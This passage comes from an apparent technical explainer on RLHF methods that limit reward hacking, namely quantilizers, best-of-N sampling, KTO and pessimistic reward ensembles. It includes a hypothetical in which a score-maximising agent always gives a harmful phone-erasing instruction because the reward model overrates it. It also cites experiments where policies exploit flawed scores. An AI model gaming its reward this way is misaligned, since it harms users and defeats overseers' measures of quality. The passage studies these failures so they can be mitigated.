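In practice, a developer could sample a large number of answers, keep the top tenth and return one of them at random.

This rule limits the damage a bad score can do. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. If each answer does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference model. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times.

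Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers contains an instruction that erases the phone, and the reward model mistakenly scores those answers above all the others. An agent that maximises the score always gives that instruction. Best-of-N sampling with 10,000 samples gives it 63% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it once in 1,000 answers. The developer can use the quantilizer without knowing that the mistake exists or which answers it affects.

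On the running example, the top tenth consists of all the complete answers, which make up 5% of the total, and the best-scoring 5% from among the partial ones. The quantilizer therefore writes half of each. Quantile rewards and best-of-N sampling have similar limits, as the table shows:

| Method | Complete | Partial | Bad | Largest possible increase for any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 60% | 35% | – |
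| Quantile reward, β = 0.1 | 39% | 61% | 0% | × 10 |
| Best of 11 | 43% | 57% | 0% | × 11 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | × 10 |

The first two methods are similar because, as Matrenok and colleagues explain, the best policy under a quantile reward is roughly what best-of-N sampling produces when N is 1/β + 1. The quantilizer does slightly better under the same limit on costs, and Taylor proved that no other method can get a higher expected score within that limit. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites a proof that best-of-N gives the highest win rate against the starting model for a given KL divergence.

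Lowering q to 0.05 makes the quantilizer write only complete answers, but it also lets harm rise up to 20-fold. Lowering q further to 0.01 brings no more complete answers and lets harm rise up to 100-fold. If complete answers made up only 0.1% of the reference model's output, though, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would write 99% partial answers. The method cannot make rare good answers common without letting rare bad ones become common too.

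#### When the limit fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what the guarantee requires. He divides true performance into the score and an unscored part, which may be positive or negative. If the unscored part averages at least −k under the trusted distribution and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

average score − k/q − (1/q − 1) · c.

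The last term matters when hidden benefits and hidden harms cancel out. Suppose nine in ten trusted answers have an unscored benefit of 1 and the rest have an unscored harm of 9, so the average is zero. If the harmful answers are the top tenth by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 writes only harmful answers and loses 9 points on average, which is the worst case the formula allows with k = 0. Quantilization has no guarantee of this kind if the hidden benefits have no upper limit.

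Repetition also weakens the limit. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a conversation is similar. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of three replies separately, a particular combination of replies can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. A single answer can also become 1,000 times as likely if developers train a model to imitate the top tenth of its answers, then repeat the process twice, each time treating the new model as the trusted one.

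Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Each task used a flawed score. In pinball, for example, an agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human or recorded demonstrations, and on all three tasks they beat agents trained to maximise the flawed score. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. On pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

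Tests with newer models have mostly used a softer form of best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes soft best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring answer. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. Under one kind of modelling error, soft selection raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single value of λ was best for every kind of error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

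#### Removing the trusted model

All these limits depend on the reference model. Some methods drop it and give the policy a bonus for staying varied instead, with the reward

r(y) − α · log π(y).

The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)/α), which no longer contains π0(y). An absurd answer that the reference model would almost never write can become as likely as a sensible one with the same score.

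*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested such a bonus, adjusted for answer length, by training Pythia models of three sizes to write summaries. At a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, all three began to exploit the reward model. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point with the bonus, although it trained stably with a KL penalty. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the differences between sizes may be noise.

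### Learning from accepted and rejected answers

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), introduced in 2024, learns from single answers that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the reference point isn't another answer. It is z₀, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model, as measured by the KL divergence. An answer's distance from this point is

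h = log(π(y)/π0(y)) − z₀,

and training maximises the average of

- λ_D · σ(βh) for a desirable answer
- λ_U · σ(−βh) for an undesirable answer.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count. Raising the probability of a desirable answer increases its value, but by less and less once the answer is far above the reference point.

Suppose people label the phone answers at the rates that the outside-option model predicts. They accept 88% of complete answers, 82% of partial ones and 27% of bad ones. At the start of training, the average push on an answer is proportional to λ_D times its acceptance rate minus λ_U times its rejection rate:

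| Weight of a rejection compared with an acceptance | Complete | Partial | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.76 | +0.64 | −0.46 |
| 5 | +0.28 | −0.09 | −3.39 |

If acceptances and rejections have equal weight, KTO encourages the partial answer almost as strongly as the complete one. It discourages partial answers only if a rejection counts at least 4.5 times as much as an acceptance, and beyond 7.4 times it discourages complete answers too. The ratio of the weights therefore sets the acceptance rate an answer needs to be encouraged. To choose a ratio that discourages only partial answers, developers would need to know the acceptance rates of both kinds of answer quite precisely, and those rates vary from prompt to prompt.

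The labels do give KTO a zero point, which ordinary comparisons lack, and people can supply them with a single click. But KTO tends to exaggerate the majority view. If we treat z₀ as fixed, an answer's value keeps rising with its probability whether 55% or 95% of people accept it, so both answers have the same long-run target, though the second reaches it faster.

Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their experiments because it departs from the usual objective and because it had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests on similar benchmarks. Preference pairs were available in those tests, so the results don't show which method is best when developers have only single labels.

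### Lowering scores that look unreliable

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. One sign of this is disagreement. Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random settings, and use all of them as an ensemble. Pessimistic training then replaces the average score with a lower one, for example

lowest score: min(r₁(y), …, r_K(y)), or

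penalised mean: average score − λ · standard deviation.

Three reward models might score the phone answers like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.6, 2.0, 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.51 |
| Partial | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Padded | 5.5, 0.0, −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.36 |

Both formulas give a low score to the padded answer, which only one reward model overrates. A policy trained on that model alone would have learned to write it. But the lowest score also puts the partial answer above the complete one, and the penalised mean makes them practically equal. This happens because complete answers are rare in the reward models' training data and partial ones are common, so the models' scores differ more on complete answers. Halving the penalty weight λ puts the complete answer about a quarter of a point ahead again,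 so whether pessimism discourages excellent answers along with overrated ones depends on λ.

The arbitrary offset C(x) can also change which answer wins when answers are compared by their lowest score across reward models. Suppose the first of two reward models scores the padded answer 5.5 and the complete one 2.0, while the second scores them 0.0 and 2.0. The lowest scores are 0.0 and 2.0, so the complete answer wins. If the second model had added 5.5 to every score on this prompt, it would predict the same preferences, but the lowest scores would be 5.5 and 2.0, and the padded answer would win. Developers can prevent this by subtracting each model's score for a common reference answer before combining the scores.

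*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in an artificial setting designed by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model simulates the ground truth and labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models. But the gold model has none of the human labellers' blind spots. If every reward model in an ensemble learns from people who overlook the missing restore instructions, they will all overrate the partial answer, and their agreement will make the score seem reliable. Combining models can help even without pessimism, as merging five reward models did in the experiments on Preference As Reward.

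Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so newer methods try to get a pessimistic score from one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) looks for overrated answers while the reward model is being trained. It samples several answers to a prompt, favours those the reward model scores highly, and trains the reward model to lower their scores while still predicting the labelled preferences. An answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. Complete answers might also score too low under this method if the comparisons contain few of them.

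*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score, then picking the answer with the highest adjusted score. This leaves the reward model unchanged. The tests cover maths and general reasoning, where correct answers are easy to check. Open-ended requests are a harder test because an unfamiliar answer may be unusually good rather than wrong.

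### Which problem each objective addresses

| Objective | Missing zero | Errors at the top of the scale | Settling for mediocre answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained RLHF | Partly: developers measure quality to set a target, but only for the average | Yes, if the target is right | Only if the target is well above the mediocre answer's score |
| Quantile reward | No: it ranks answers only against the reference model's | Limits them: no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely | Partly: it widens small gaps between common kinds of answer |
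| Nash learning | No | No: the policy learns whatever the judge prefers | Yes with a weak KL penalty, if the judge prefers the better answer |
| Quantilizer | No | Limits them: no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely | Only if good answers fill most of the top q |
| KTO | Yes: people accept or reject single answers | No | Only if rejections count for much more than acceptances |
| Ensembles and pessimism | No | Yes, where the reward models disagree | No, and a strong penalty can make it worse |
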